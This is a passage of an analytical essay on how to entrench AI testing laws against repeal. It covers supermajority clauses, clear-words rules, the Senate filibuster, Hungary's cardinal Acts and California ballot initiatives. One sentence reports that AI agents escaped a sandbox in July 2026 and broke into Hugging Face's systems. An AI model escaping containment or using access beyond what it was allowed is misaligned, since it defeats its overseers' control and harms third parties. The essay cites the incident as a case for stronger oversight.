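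*p* × *c* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *B*.

Suppose *p* is 0.6, *c* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.5. The left side is then 0.18 *G* and the right side is 0.20 *B*. Although the rule is more likely to stay good than go bad, the clause does slightly more harm than good if the two losses are equal, because legislators are more likely to want to repeal a bad rule than a good one.

People who fear the AI companies' influence expect captured legislators to repeal sound rules often, and seldom to repeal bad rules that shelter the companies from competitors. Assume that a rule has a 0.6 probability (*p*) of being good, and that without an entrenchment clause, later legislators would repeal a good rule with probability *c* = 0.5 and a bad one with probability *d* = 0.2. If *G* is the harm from losing a good rule and *B* is the harm from keeping a bad one, the clause prevents an expected harm of 0.30 *G* and causes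 an expected harm of 0.08 *B*. The clause is then worth having unless a bad rule does nearly four times as much damage as losing a good one. Much of the disagreement about entrenching AI law is about *c* and *p*, and the legislators who vote for a law are poor judges of *p* because they have just decided that the law is good.

The sum counts only results, but Klarman objects that the clause overrides a majority, whether or not the majority is wise. Someone who shares this objection can count each blocked repeal as a harm of size *V*, which adds (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*) × *V* to the right-hand side.

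The chance that untested AI will cause a catastrophe could make *G* enormous. Winter and Bullock reply that advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, so a bad rule that delayed it could do enormous harm too.

### Protecting the body and leaving the thresholds open

Some parts of the example AI law would become outdated faster than others, so the drafters could entrench some parts and leave the rest to ordinary votes. The natural choice is to entrench the testing body and its powers but not the technical thresholds. In the table, *c* stays at 0.3 and *d* at 0.5, and the values of *p* are invented.

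| Part of the law | Chance it is still sound (*p*) | Good rule saved | Bad rule kept | Entrench only if *G* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 15 times *B* |
| Whole law as one package | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.1 times *B* |
| Testing body and its powers | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.4 times *B* |

If the losses are equal, the testing body is worth protecting but the threshold clearly is not. The case for the body is weaker once Klarman's concern, the harm of overriding a majority, is included. The clause is then worthwhile only if that harm is less than about two fifths of the harm of losing a sound testing body.

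Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives a reason to expect an oversight body to become outdated more slowly than its rules. Hadfield distinguishes rules about AI from the institutions that produce and apply them, and proposes a national registry where developers would have to disclose their most advanced models. The registry's first threshold, proposed in 2023, was just above the size of the largest model then available, and Hadfield and two co-authors fully expected it to change. The registry would still be useful after many such changes, because its purpose is to let the government see what companies are building.

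Entrenching the testing body but not the threshold has its own difficulties. On Gilbert's reasoning, transition costs alone favour the opposite arrangement. Moving a threshold slightly affects few developers, so its costs are mostly variable, which favours entrenchment. Rebuilding a testing body has large fixed costs, and a two-thirds rule might allow only repairs too small to justify them. Any fixed threshold is almost certain to be wrong, which seems to outweigh the cost argument for entrenching it. The fixed costs of rebuilding the body are a reason to entrench as little of its internal design as possible.

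Drafters can also get the basic powers wrong. Winter and Bullock praise the European Union's AI Act for leaving much of the definition of a high-risk general model to a regulator, but the Act itself fixed the focus on models rather than the companies that make them. Companies are now often unsure whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own legal duties. A power to test "models before public release" could become just as outdated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At a LawAI event the next month, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold called for more visibility into how companies use AI internally, which a body confined to released models could not provide.

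The protected part should therefore be short and general. It should establish a public body, let it inspect and test advanced AI systems wherever companies use them, and require companies to cooperate. Everything else, including thresholds and test methods, would stay open to change. The two-thirds clause could expire after ten years, which would meet most of Paine's objection and give legislators a date by which to check whether the body is still useful. The drafters would also have to let elected officials supervise the body closely, since letting it set the thresholds gives unelected staff a good deal of power over a large industry.

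## Clear-words requirements and supermajority rules

A clause requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal an AI testing law works only if judges or legislators are willing to enforce it against a simple majority that clearly wants repeal. A clear-words requirement is much milder because it blocks only implied repeal. A majority can still end the testing if it says so plainly in a new law.

### Britain's constitutional statutes

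In 2001 a court convicted Steven Thoburn, a Sunderland greengrocer, of using scales that weighed only in pounds and ounces. Ministers had imposed the metric rules under a power in the European Communities Act 1972. Thoburn's lawyers argued that the later Weights and Measures Act 1985, which allowed traders to use pounds as well as kilograms, had impliedly repealed the ministers' power to make rules that conflicted with it.

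In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), Lord Justice Laws found no real conflict between the Weights and Measures Act 1985 and the European Communities Act 1972, which was enough to decide the case. He also said that the 1972 Act was a "constitutional statute" and immune from implied repeal. He defined a constitutional statute as one that shapes the relationship between citizen and state in some general way, or changes the scope of fundamental rights. His examples ranged from Magna Carta to the Human Rights Act. A later Act could override such a statute only by express words, or by words so specific that the inference of repeal was "irresistible".

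Young imagines two Acts, one giving women a right to equal pay and a later one stating that male firefighters shall earn more than female ones. If the equal-pay Act is an ordinary statute, the later Act prevails. If it is a constitutional statute, judges apply equal pay until Parliament says, for instance, that the firefighters' rate applies "notwithstanding" the earlier Act.

The UK Supreme Court took a stricter line in *H v Lord Advocate* (2012), which concerned a couple whom the United States wanted to extradite from Scotland. The judges had to decide whether the Extradition Act 2003 had implicitly removed an appeal that the Scotland Act 1998 allowed. Lord Hope said that it had not, because the "fundamental constitutional nature" of the Scotland Act meant that only an express enactment could alter it. Under this approach, the irresistible inference that Laws had allowed would not be enough.

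The legal scholars Farrah Ahmed and Adam Perry have criticised this stricter view. Parliament can make its intention unmistakable without stating it expressly, and a judge who ignores that intention because certain words are missing is no longer just working out what Parliament meant. Laws's version avoids this problem.

Clear words need not be very precise. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by unionist politicians from Northern Ireland that trade rules agreed after Brexit breached the Act of Union of 1800, which promised equal footing in trade with Britain. The Brexit legislation did not mention the Act of Union, but it made "every enactment" subject to the withdrawal agreement. The judges held that this was clear enough and called the dispute about constitutional statutes academic.

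An AI testing law would probably not qualify as a constitutional statute, because it regulates companies and Laws had in mind Acts that settle how the state treats its citizens. Young adds that it is often unclear how judges decide which Acts qualify. Drafters would instead have to rely on a written instruction to judges, as in the Human Rights Act. Young quotes Lord Hoffmann on the closely related rule that protects fundamental rights, under which Parliament must "squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost". If a government intends to end testing, a clear-words rule can do little more than make it say so openly and face the political consequences.

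### American clauses that require express words

Congress has written clear-words requirements into several statutes. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and hold hearings, provides that no later statute supersedes it "except to the extent that it does so expressly". The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is stricter, requiring a later law to supersede it "in specific terms", by referring to the Act and declaring that the new law supersedes it.

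The Social Security Act shields benefits from creditors, and a similar clause allows later laws to change this protection only by expressly referring to that section. In 2002 the government began withholding part of James Lockhart's Social Security payments because he had not repaid his student loans. A 1991 law had removed time limits on collecting student loans, and a 1996 law had expressly allowed the government to take Social Security benefits to pay debts. Some of Lockhart's debts were more than ten years old, and he argued that the time limit still protected his benefits from collection of those debts because the 1991 law did not mention Social Security.

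The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in *Lockhart v. United States* (2005), finding it sufficient that the 1996 law referred to the Social Security section by number. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but wanted to settle the larger question. He argued that a clause demanding an express reference cannot defeat a later statute whose meaning is clear, because a legislature may make its will known "in whatever fashion it deems appropriate", including by contradicting an earlier law.

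A majority adopted much the same position in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). In 2010 Congress reduced the mandatory minimum sentences for crack cocaine. Edward Dorsey and Corey Hill committed their offences before the change, and judges sentenced them after it. An 1871 statute keeps old penalties in force for old offences unless the repealing Act "shall so expressly provide", and the 2010 Act had no such provision. By five votes to four, the Court gave both men the benefit of the new law. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Congress can exempt a new statute from an old one "either expressly or by implication as it chooses". He found a "fair implication" that Congress had meant the lighter sentences to apply, based partly on the Act's instruction to revise the sentencing guidelines urgently.

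The dissenters accepted that the 1871 Congress could not bind the 2010 one. They disagreed about whether the implication was strong enough.

An American clear-words clause is thus advice to judges about doubtful cases. Suppose the example AI law contained one, and a later statute on medical software let hospitals use any product the drug regulator had approved. A judge could reasonably read that statute as leaving the duty to test in place. If the later statute instead said that developers of medical AI need not submit their models to anybody, *Dorsey* suggests that the duty would end for those developers, even though the new statute did not mention the AI law. The clause is easy to include and worth having, mostly because Congress passes very long bills that few members read in full.

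### Two weeks in New Zealand

Supermajority clauses are more ambitious, and New Zealand is the clearest recent example of a legislature that adopted one and then reversed its decision. In 2022 the Labour government was moving water services from local councils to four new public bodies. On 22 November the Green MP Eugenie Sage proposed a clause to protect public ownership. The clause, in the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Water Services Entities Bill* (2022), allowed section 116, the ownership provision, to be repealed or amended only by "60% of all the members" or by a majority in a referendum.

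The House's rules, its Standing Orders, require members to pass an entrenching clause by the same majority that the clause would require of later Parliaments. This is close to the symmetric entrenchment that Rappaport and McGinnis favour. Labour and the Greens had 74 votes, or 62 percent, and National and ACT cast 43 against. Oakley recounts that ministers first sought the other parties' support for a 75 percent clause and failed to get it. The Greens then chose 60 percent because they and Labour could reach that threshold alone.

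Eight constitutional lawyers protested in an open letter that the clause extended entrenchment from basic constitutional matters to social policy. Sage correctly replied that the clause followed the Standing Orders exactly. On 4 December Chris Hipkins, who managed the government's business in the House, announced that Labour would remove the clause. "Labour should have withdrawn its support. We didn't," he said, according to RNZ's *Three Waters* (2022). Two days later members removed it by 104 votes to 10, with only the Greens opposed, and the bill passed on 8 December.

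The clause protected section 116 but not itself, so a bare majority could have repealed it and then section 116. National and its two partners took office in late 2023 with 68 of 123 seats (55 percent), and in February 2024 they repealed the whole water law. If the clause had survived, they would have been six votes short of the required 60 percent and would have had to either obey the clause or first remove it by simple majority.

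The six entrenched provisions of the Electoral Act, by contrast, have lasted since 1956. They cover matters such as the voting age, the length of Parliament's term and the method of voting. Every party voted for them, and the House kept them when it rewrote its electoral law in 1993. In 2018 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court, conceded that an Act passed without the required majority would be invalid. The Supreme Court remarked that the "pendulum has swung in favour of enforceability", but did not have to decide the question.

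Oakley infers from this contrast that New Zealand now has two constitutional conventions, meaning rules that politicians treat as binding although courts do not enforce them. The first reserves entrenchment for the basic rules of democracy, and the second sets the threshold at 75 percent, which normally requires the main opposition party's consent. MPs had already refused in 2016 to entrench public ownership of a state-backed bank. In Oakley's view, a clause protecting AI testing would break the first convention however many MPs voted for it. A supporter of the clause might answer that AI could threaten elections, but most of a testing body's work would still look like ordinary safety policy.

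The episode also poses a problem for symmetric entrenchment. The water clause had the support that the theory requires, but almost nobody defended it two weeks later. A 60 percent majority is good evidence of wide agreement only if it includes people from different sides, and this one consisted of a governing party and its ally. The House has since changed its Standing Orders to stop members from considering an entrenching clause under urgency and to require a committee to hear public submissions on it first.

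### Ordinary majorities and special thresholds

Britain had a two-thirds rule for calling early elections from 2011 to 2022. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act set elections five years apart to stop prime ministers from choosing a convenient date. An early election could follow a vote of no confidence, or a motion passed with votes equal to two thirds of all seats in the Commons (434 of 650). In April 2017 Theresa May asked for an early election and won by 522 votes to 13.

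In the autumn of 2019, Boris Johnson failed three times to get the two-thirds majority that the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required for a motion to hold an early election. The third motion, on 28 October, got 299 votes. The next day the Commons passed a short bill setting an election for 12 December, which needed only a simple majority. It got 438 votes, four more than the two-thirds rule would have required. There was no sensible objection to this route, because the two-thirds rule applied to motions and nothing in the 2011 Act protected it from a later Act. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022.

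Before that, the rule did let Labour, the main opposition party, prevent an election through September and October while Parliament argued about leaving the European Union without a deal. Once enough other parties were ready to support a bill for an election, Labour could no longer block one.

In a case close to the example AI law, American legislators tried to protect a public body with special procedures. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, created the Independent Payment Advisory Board. Its fifteen members were to propose savings in Medicare, the public health programme for older people, whenever costs grew faster than a set rate. Their proposals would take effect unless Congress replaced them with other savings. Congress could end this process only by a resolution introduced by 1 February 2017 and passed by three fifths of all members of each house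 by 15 August 2017. The Act also ruled out of order any bill that would change the fast-track procedure for the board's proposals.

Congress missed the 2017 window. If the text had bound later members, the board would have been permanent. But in February 2018, a section of a budget act repealed the provision that created it. The Senate passed the act 71 to 28 and the House passed it 240 to 186. The House vote was 21 short of three fifths of the members, but the bill still became law. This shows that an ordinary statute was enough to repeal the provision. It does not prove that members would have broken the three-fifths rule in a vote on the board alone, since the House had voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board three months earlier.

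Opponents hardly needed to repeal the board, because no president ever nominated anyone to it and Medicare costs never grew fast enough to trigger its duties. Its elaborate defences guarded against repeal but not against other ways of stopping it, such as leaving its seats empty.

Washington State's courts eventually removed a rule, repeatedly approved by voters, that required a two-thirds vote of each house to raise taxes. The rule was an ordinary statute, and in 2010 legislators suspended it by simple majority to pass a budget. Voters restored it that November. The next year a bill to narrow a tax break for banks won a majority in the state's House, but the Speaker ruled that it had failed because it lacked a two-thirds vote.

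In *League of Education Voters v. State* (2013), the state's Supreme Court struck down the requirement, six to three. The state constitution provides that no bill becomes law without the votes of a majority of the members elected to each house. The state argued that this was a minimum that a statute could raise, but the majority held that it was the standard for all ordinary bills and that only a constitutional amendment could require more. The court refused to review the Speaker's ruling but did decide whether the statute was valid. Much American AI legislation is state law, so a state drafter who wants a two-thirds clause should first read the state's constitution.

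### Hungary's two-thirds laws

Hungary's supermajority rule has a firmer legal basis because it is in the constitution. Article T of *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (Ministry of Justice, 2026) requires the votes of two thirds of the members present to pass or change certain statutes, called cardinal Acts. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, wrote that constitution in 2011, after winning two thirds of the seats with about 53 percent of the vote. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, counts about 35 subjects that the constitution reserved for cardinal Acts, including family policy and taxation. Molnár (2026), in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* ("Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments"), reports that Fidesz passed hundreds of these Acts.

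Hungary's two-thirds rule did not restrain the next party to win a two-thirds majority. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than a two-thirds majority requires, as Brussels Signal (2026) reported. On 13 July members passed a constitutional amendment by 139 to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). Among other changes, the amendment shortened the list of subjects that need a cardinal Act.

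The government's stated reason, quoted by Molnár, was that the list restricted any democratic majority short of two thirds more than necessary. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), ordinary Acts can now regulate the basic rules of the pension system, some central bank matters and the framework for freedom of information, among other subjects. Elections, the presidency, the Constitutional Court, citizenship, farmland and the protection of families stay under the two-thirds rule, though the government's first draft would have removed farmland.

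Tisza met the two-thirds threshold because Hungary's electoral law, which Fidesz had also written, gives the largest party many more seats than its share of the vote. In a strictly proportional parliament, 53 percent would have brought about 106 seats, and Fidesz's pension and tax rules would still stand. The strength of a two-thirds rule therefore depends on how often one party can win two thirds of the seats. According to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026), Tisza plans a more proportional system so that no single party can do so again. If it succeeds, any rules that still require a two-thirds vote will be far harder to change than those Orbán left behind.

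Some of Magyar's sympathisers are uneasy. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at a Hungarian human rights group who want Orbán's system gone, object in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* that the public had only five days to comment on the amendment. They also call the shortening of the list controversial. Gizińska notes the paradox that Magyar is using a constitutional majority to make rapid changes alone, the same practice for which critics condemned Fidesz.

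Hungary's experience is rather discouraging for AI oversight. Had Orbán's parliament protected an AI testing body by cardinal Act, a successor with 55 percent of the seats could not have changed it, but the government that did succeed him won by a landslide and could have abolished it within weeks. A supermajority rule protects a law only until its opponents win by a landslide, which tends to happen when voters most want to undo what the last government did.

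### The Senate's 60 votes

Most bills in the U.S. Senate need 60 votes because of the filibuster. Under Rule XXII of the Senate's standing rules, debate on a bill ends only when three fifths of all senators vote for cloture, the motion to close it. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, explains that opponents can block a bill by voting against cloture, so they do not have to make long speeches.

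Two rules protect this threshold. Rule V carries the Senate's rules over from one Congress to the next unless senators change them as the rules provide. Rule XXII sets a higher bar for ending debate on a rules change, two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all vote. Together the two rules work much like a self-entrenched clause. In March 2026 Republican senator Ron Johnson suggested a vote on changing the threshold under the 67-vote procedure, and Everett (2026), in *Republican floats vote on filibuster*, described the vote as bound to fail.

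Majorities have found a way round, which senators call the nuclear option. It works roughly like this:

1. A vote to end debate gets a majority but fewer than 60 votes.
2. The majority leader raises a point of order, claiming that a simple majority is enough for this kind of business.
3. The presiding officer follows the text of Rule XXII and rejects the claim.
4. The leader appeals to the full Senate, which can overturn the ruling by a simple majority.
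5. The outcome becomes a precedent, and later presiding officers follow it.

Democrats used this procedure in 2013 for most executive and judicial nominees, and Republicans used it in 2017 for the Supreme Court, as PolitiFact recounts. The vote was 52 to 48 both times. The text of Rule XXII did not change, so someone reading it would still think that a nominee needs 60 votes.

The threshold for bills stays in place because enough senators want it. President Trump pressed Republicans throughout 2026 to remove it so that they could pass his bill on voting rules. According to Roll Call (2026), their leader, John Thune, never had the votes. One Republican senator said that more of his colleagues opposed the change than would admit it. The opponents expected their party to be in the minority again, and it lost the Senate in November.

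Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. They need 51 votes to set a new precedent, because Vice President Vance would break a tie against them, so they can lose five. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) names four members of the caucus who publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster: Fetterman, Rosen, Warner and King. Smaller changes seem to have more support, such as exempting some kinds of bill or making opponents hold the floor and speak. None of them would achieve much before 2029, because President Trump could veto the resulting bills and Democrats are 11 votes short of overriding him. Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, who thinks the filibuster "as we know" it is doomed if Democrats win the presidency in 2028.

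### Protecting a law that does not exist yet

The 60-vote rule lets 41 senators block the repeal of an AI oversight law, which supporters sometimes count as protection, but it also lets 41 senators block the law from passing. As of the end of 2026, Congress has not passed a law like the example, so for now the rule makes one harder to pass. If all 56 Democrats supported testing, they would still need four Republicans. If a sponsor found them, the law would be fairly safe from repeal. It would also have passed under the same threshold its opponents would face, as Rappaport and McGinnis would want.

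The rule also partly protects state AI laws, because a separate bill to preempt them would need 60 votes. That is one reason opponents of state regulation put a ten-year ban on it into a budget bill in 2025. Congress can pass such bills through reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate and so needs only a simple majority, if their contents concern taxes and spending. To qualify, senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

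Abolishing the filibuster would make a testing law easier to pass and to repeal. If a new majority removed the filibuster in 2029 and passed the example AI law with 51 votes, a different majority could repeal the law with 51 votes in 2033. Whether that is worthwhile for supporters depends on how long they think they would otherwise wait for 60 votes.

The 60-vote rule covers only some of the ways to undo the law. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that the House and the president agree to any step that requires their approval.

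| Step | Senate votes needed |
|---|---|
| Pass the AI law | 60 |
| Repeal it | 60 |
| Approve the testing body's yearly money | 60 |
| Cancel money written into the law itself, through reconciliation | 51 |
| Confirm a new head of the body | 51 |
| Cancel one of the body's regulations soon after it issues it | 51 |
| Lower the 60-vote threshold by precedent | 51 |

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 makes the regulations vulnerable. It gives Congress a short period to cancel a new agency rule by a resolution that senators cannot filibuster, and the agency may not then issue substantially the same rule. A testing body that set its own computing threshold could therefore lose it with 51 Senate votes, and would need a new statute to restore anything like it.

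The Senate's 60-vote rule works against the body when it depends on yearly funding, because 41 senators can hold up the bill that contains its money. Congress usually avoids a gap by extending last year's spending for a few months, but that would help only a body that already had a budget. A majority could also add a sentence to a spending bill forbidding the body to use the money for testing. A clear-words clause would not prevent this, because the ban would be explicit.

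None of these rules does much to limit control by the executive. A president needs 51 Senate votes to confirm a friendly agency head and none to leave the post empty, as happened with the Medicare board. The British two-thirds rule of 2011 suggests a way to use supermajorities against executive control that drafters tend to overlook. It did not bind Parliament, but it bound the prime minister, who could not call an election without either the votes or a new Act. A British AI Act could likewise let ministers raise the testing threshold or suspend the duty to test only if two thirds of MPs approve. A court could enforce that limit against a minister without a dispute over parliamentary sovereignty. The government could still pass an Act to remove the requirement, but it would have to introduce a bill, defend it in both houses and find time for it.

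## Constitutional provisions and laws passed by voters

The judges who struck down Washington State's two-thirds rule for taxes said such a rule would be valid if it were in the state constitution. Putting a rule in a constitution is the accepted way to bind a later legislature in the United States. A constitution ranks above statutes, so there is no need to explain how one majority can bind the next, and the main difficulty is getting a clause into the constitution.

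### The arithmetic of Article V

If every member of Congress votes, proposing an amendment to the U.S. Constitution takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. The president has no veto. Ratification then takes 38 states, which normally act through their legislatures. Every state except Nebraska has two legislative houses, so opponents can block an amendment by controlling one house in each of 13 states.

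Members of Congress have introduced about 12,000 amendments since 1789. Congress sent 33 of them to the states, which ratified 27. Many of the proposals were gestures that their sponsors never expected to pass, but even serious ones nearly always fail in Congress. The last amendment both proposed and ratified in modern times lowered the voting age to eighteen in 1971. Congress has not sent the states an amendment since 1978.

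Under Article V, only Congress or a convention can propose an amendment, and neither has proposed one on AI. No resolution to put AI oversight in the Constitution seems to have come near a vote. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the most sweeping federal plan of 2026, which would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently prohibit AI systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Because it is an ordinary bill, a later Congress could end the ban by passing another one.

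The failure of the child labour amendment suggests that an amendment on AI oversight would be hard to ratify. After the Supreme Court struck down federal child labour laws in 1918 and 1922, Congress proposed an amendment in 1924 that would have given it the power to regulate child labour. Only 28 of the 36 states then needed ever ratified it. Congress banned most child labour by ordinary statute in 1938, and a Court with new members upheld the ban in 1941. Supporters of AI testing need an amendment less than opponents of child labour did, because Congress can almost certainly regulate AI companies already. An amendment would add only permanence, which is a weak argument for persuading the 38 states now needed to ratify it.

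### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1919, wrote the control of an industry into the Constitution by banning the making and sale of "intoxicating liquors". Its history shows how much of the example AI law an amendment would protect.

Under Article V, the Eighteenth Amendment could be repealed only by another amendment, which took thirteen years. But it did not define "intoxicating", so Congress did that by statute, setting the limit at half a percent of alcohol. In March 1933 Congress passed another statute raising the limit for beer to 3.2 percent. Americans could buy legal beer in April, eight months before the states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment and ended Prohibition. Similarly, if an amendment required tests of "the most capable AI models" without defining them, Congress could define them by a computing threshold and later change that threshold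 by an ordinary vote.

Enforcement of the Eighteenth Amendment also depended on yearly funding. Congress never gave the federal enforcement bureau enough agents to police the country, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. An amendment could fix a budget for a testing body, but the U.S. Constitution has never done this for any agency, and a dollar figure chosen in 2027 would soon be out of date. Presidents would still choose the body's head unless the amendment gave that choice to someone else.

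Once public opinion had turned against Prohibition, repeal took under ten months from Congress's vote to ratification by the thirty-sixth state. Article V could block an ordinary majority but not a landslide, and much the same was true of Hungary's two-thirds rule in 2026.

### How long constitutions last

A constitutional clause can also disappear along with its constitution. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that a typical national constitution written since 1789 lasts about nineteen years. Jefferson worked out the same figure from mortality tables. The U.S. Constitution, in force since 1789, is an extreme exception.

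They also found that, up to a point, constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer. They argue that people who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it. This correlation cannot show that loosening an amendment rule would make a constitution last longer, because peaceful countries may both choose flexible constitutions and keep them. But it suggests that a drafter who makes a clause as rigid as possible may be choosing the wrong design, at least in a country whose constitution is young.

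### California's two routes

American state constitutions are far easier to amend than the federal one. In California, citizens can write an amendment and collect signatures to put it on the ballot, where a simple majority of voters can pass it. The process for a statute is the same, except that it requires fewer signatures. For the November 2026 election, a statute needed 546,651 signatures and a constitutional amendment needed 874,641.

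Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* puts the average cost of California initiative campaigns in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature. At that price, the signatures for a statute would cost about $8.2 million and those for a constitutional amendment about $5 million more, which are small sums for a large technology company.

Californians have submitted 2,152 initiatives since the state adopted the procedure in 1911, according to Klaus, Singer and Baldassare's *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (2025). Sponsors collected enough signatures for 19 percent of them, and voters passed 35 percent of those that reached the ballot, so about one in fifteen became law. Klaus and colleagues add that Californians who are unsure about a measure usually vote no. This makes an initiative hard to pass, but it also protects one that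 has passed when voters are asked to repeal it.

In 2004, California voters approved Proposition 71, which wrote a stem cell research institute into the state constitution and gave it $3 billion from state bonds. Neither the governor nor the legislature could close it or cut its budget. The bond money had nearly run out by 2019, and in 2020 voters narrowly approved another $5.5 billion. The institute's board included many people from universities that received its grants, and in 2012 the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, recommended that the state restructure the board to reduce these conflicts of interest. The institute changed its voting practices, but legislators had little power to do more, because the measure required a 70 percent vote in each house to change its statutory parts. An AI testing body entrenched in the same way, with experts from AI companies on its board,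 could have the same problem.

Passing a statute by initiative is easier than amending the constitution and, in California, protects the law nearly as well. Ballotpedia notes that California legislators need voters' approval to change such a statute unless the measure waives the requirement. No other state is as strict. Some let legislators change a voter-passed statute immediately, and others make them wait a few years or pass the change by a supermajority.

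This rule comes from the state constitution, and the statute only benefits from it, so the rule does not violate the principle in *Newton*. It is also easier to defend than a two-thirds clause passed by legislators. A majority of voters can repeal what an earlier majority of voters passed, and legislators can put a repeal on the ballot by an ordinary vote. The rule only stops the legislature from acting alone, so Klarman's objection that present majorities should rule themselves has much less force against it.

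### Proposition 24

The California Privacy Protection Agency is the best available model for a state AI testing body. It began with Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer who qualified a privacy initiative for the 2018 ballot. Legislators offered to pass their own privacy law if he withdrew the initiative, and they passed it within about a week, on the last day he could withdraw. Companies then lobbied to weaken the law, so Mactaggart proposed a second initiative. In 2020, 56 percent of voters approved it as Proposition 24, which strengthened the law and created the agency to enforce it.

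Proposition 24 lets legislators amend it by a simple majority, but only if the amendment is consistent with the measure's purposes and furthers them. The stated purposes include improving the law without weakening consumers' privacy. Therefore, 41 of the 80 members of the Assembly and 21 of the 40 senators can tighten the rules, but they need the voters' consent to loosen them.

California courts enforce such conditions. In 1988 voters passed Proposition 103, which regulated insurance rates and allowed only amendments that furthered its purposes and passed each house by a two-thirds vote. Legislators later exempted companies that sell surety bonds. The exemption had the required votes, but the California Supreme Court struck it down in *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995) because it did not further the measure's purposes. The court said it would uphold an amendment if, on any reasonable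 reading, the amendment furthered those purposes, which leaves legislators some room to weaken a measure quietly.

Proposition 24's limit on amendments has held so far. Legislators' amendments have mostly expanded the law. In 2024 they added information about brain activity to the data it protects, and in 2025 they required web browsers to offer a setting that tells sites not to sell the user's data. Bills to extend an exemption for employees' data failed in 2022, and the exemption lapsed. No court seems to have had to rule on an amendment that openly weakened the law, which is evidence that the limit discourages such amendments, and *Amwest* suggests that a court would strike one down.

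The agency's funding is also unusually secure. Proposition 24 gives it $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, and because voters wrote the sum into the statute, a hostile legislature could not simply leave it out of the budget. Ten million dollars would pay for little testing of frontier AI models, so a testing body would probably depend on legislators for the rest of its funding.

The design is weakest in protecting the agency from executive control. The governor appoints two of the five board members, including the chair, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two houses appoint one each. These officials can remove their own appointees at will.

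Proposition 24 required the agency to regulate businesses that use software to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The agency's early drafts covered some tools that only assisted a human decision and some uses of personal data to train AI. Business groups and a number of legislators objected, and in April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board to warn against overreach. In May the board narrowed the rules to software that replaces or nearly replaces human judgment. The final version took effect in January 2026, and businesses had another year to comply with the automated-decision rules. The early drafts may have been too broad, but the governor and business groups got much of what they wanted without any change to the statute, so the limit on amendments did not apply.

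### AI measures for the 2026 ballot

In the autumn of 2025, Californians filed five initiatives on AI, all of them statutes. Alexander Oldham's was the closest to the example AI law. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, it would have set up a commission of seven appointed members. Companies building advanced AI would have had to submit safety plans and notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities, and the commission could have limited the expansion if a plan was inadequate. Oldham filed the measure on 1 December 2025, the state cleared it for signature gathering on 5 February 2026, and it was withdrawn three weeks later.

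Two better-funded measures covered children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, filed the first in October, after Newsom vetoed a similar bill. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed that bill. OpenAI filed a rival measure in December that largely repeated existing law. Each contained a clause under which the measure with more votes would cancel the other.

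The two proposals also differed in how legislators could change them. Common Sense Media's would have allowed amendments by a simple majority of each house, while OpenAI's would have required two thirds. These thresholds fit each side's interests, since a group that wants stricter rules benefits if legislators can easily add to them, and a company that expects legislators to keep asking for more benefits if amendments are harder to pass.

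On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Chatbot providers would have had to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and pay for yearly independent safety audits. The joint measure kept OpenAI's two-thirds threshold and required that any amendment further the measure's purposes.

The text on the California Attorney General's website, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would amend a chapter of the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary statute, not the constitution. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026), the official review of its costs, also calls it a "proposed statutory initiative". Reporters disagreed about whether it was a constitutional amendment. CalMatters wrote that it would amend the California constitution and gave the number of signatures required as 874,641, which is the figure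 for a constitutional amendment. KQED reported that state senator Steve Padilla objected to the measure because it would amend the constitution.

The mistake did not undermine Padilla's complaint that the measure would set an unnecessarily high bar for revising the law, since the measure would have done so as a statute too.

### Locking in weak rules

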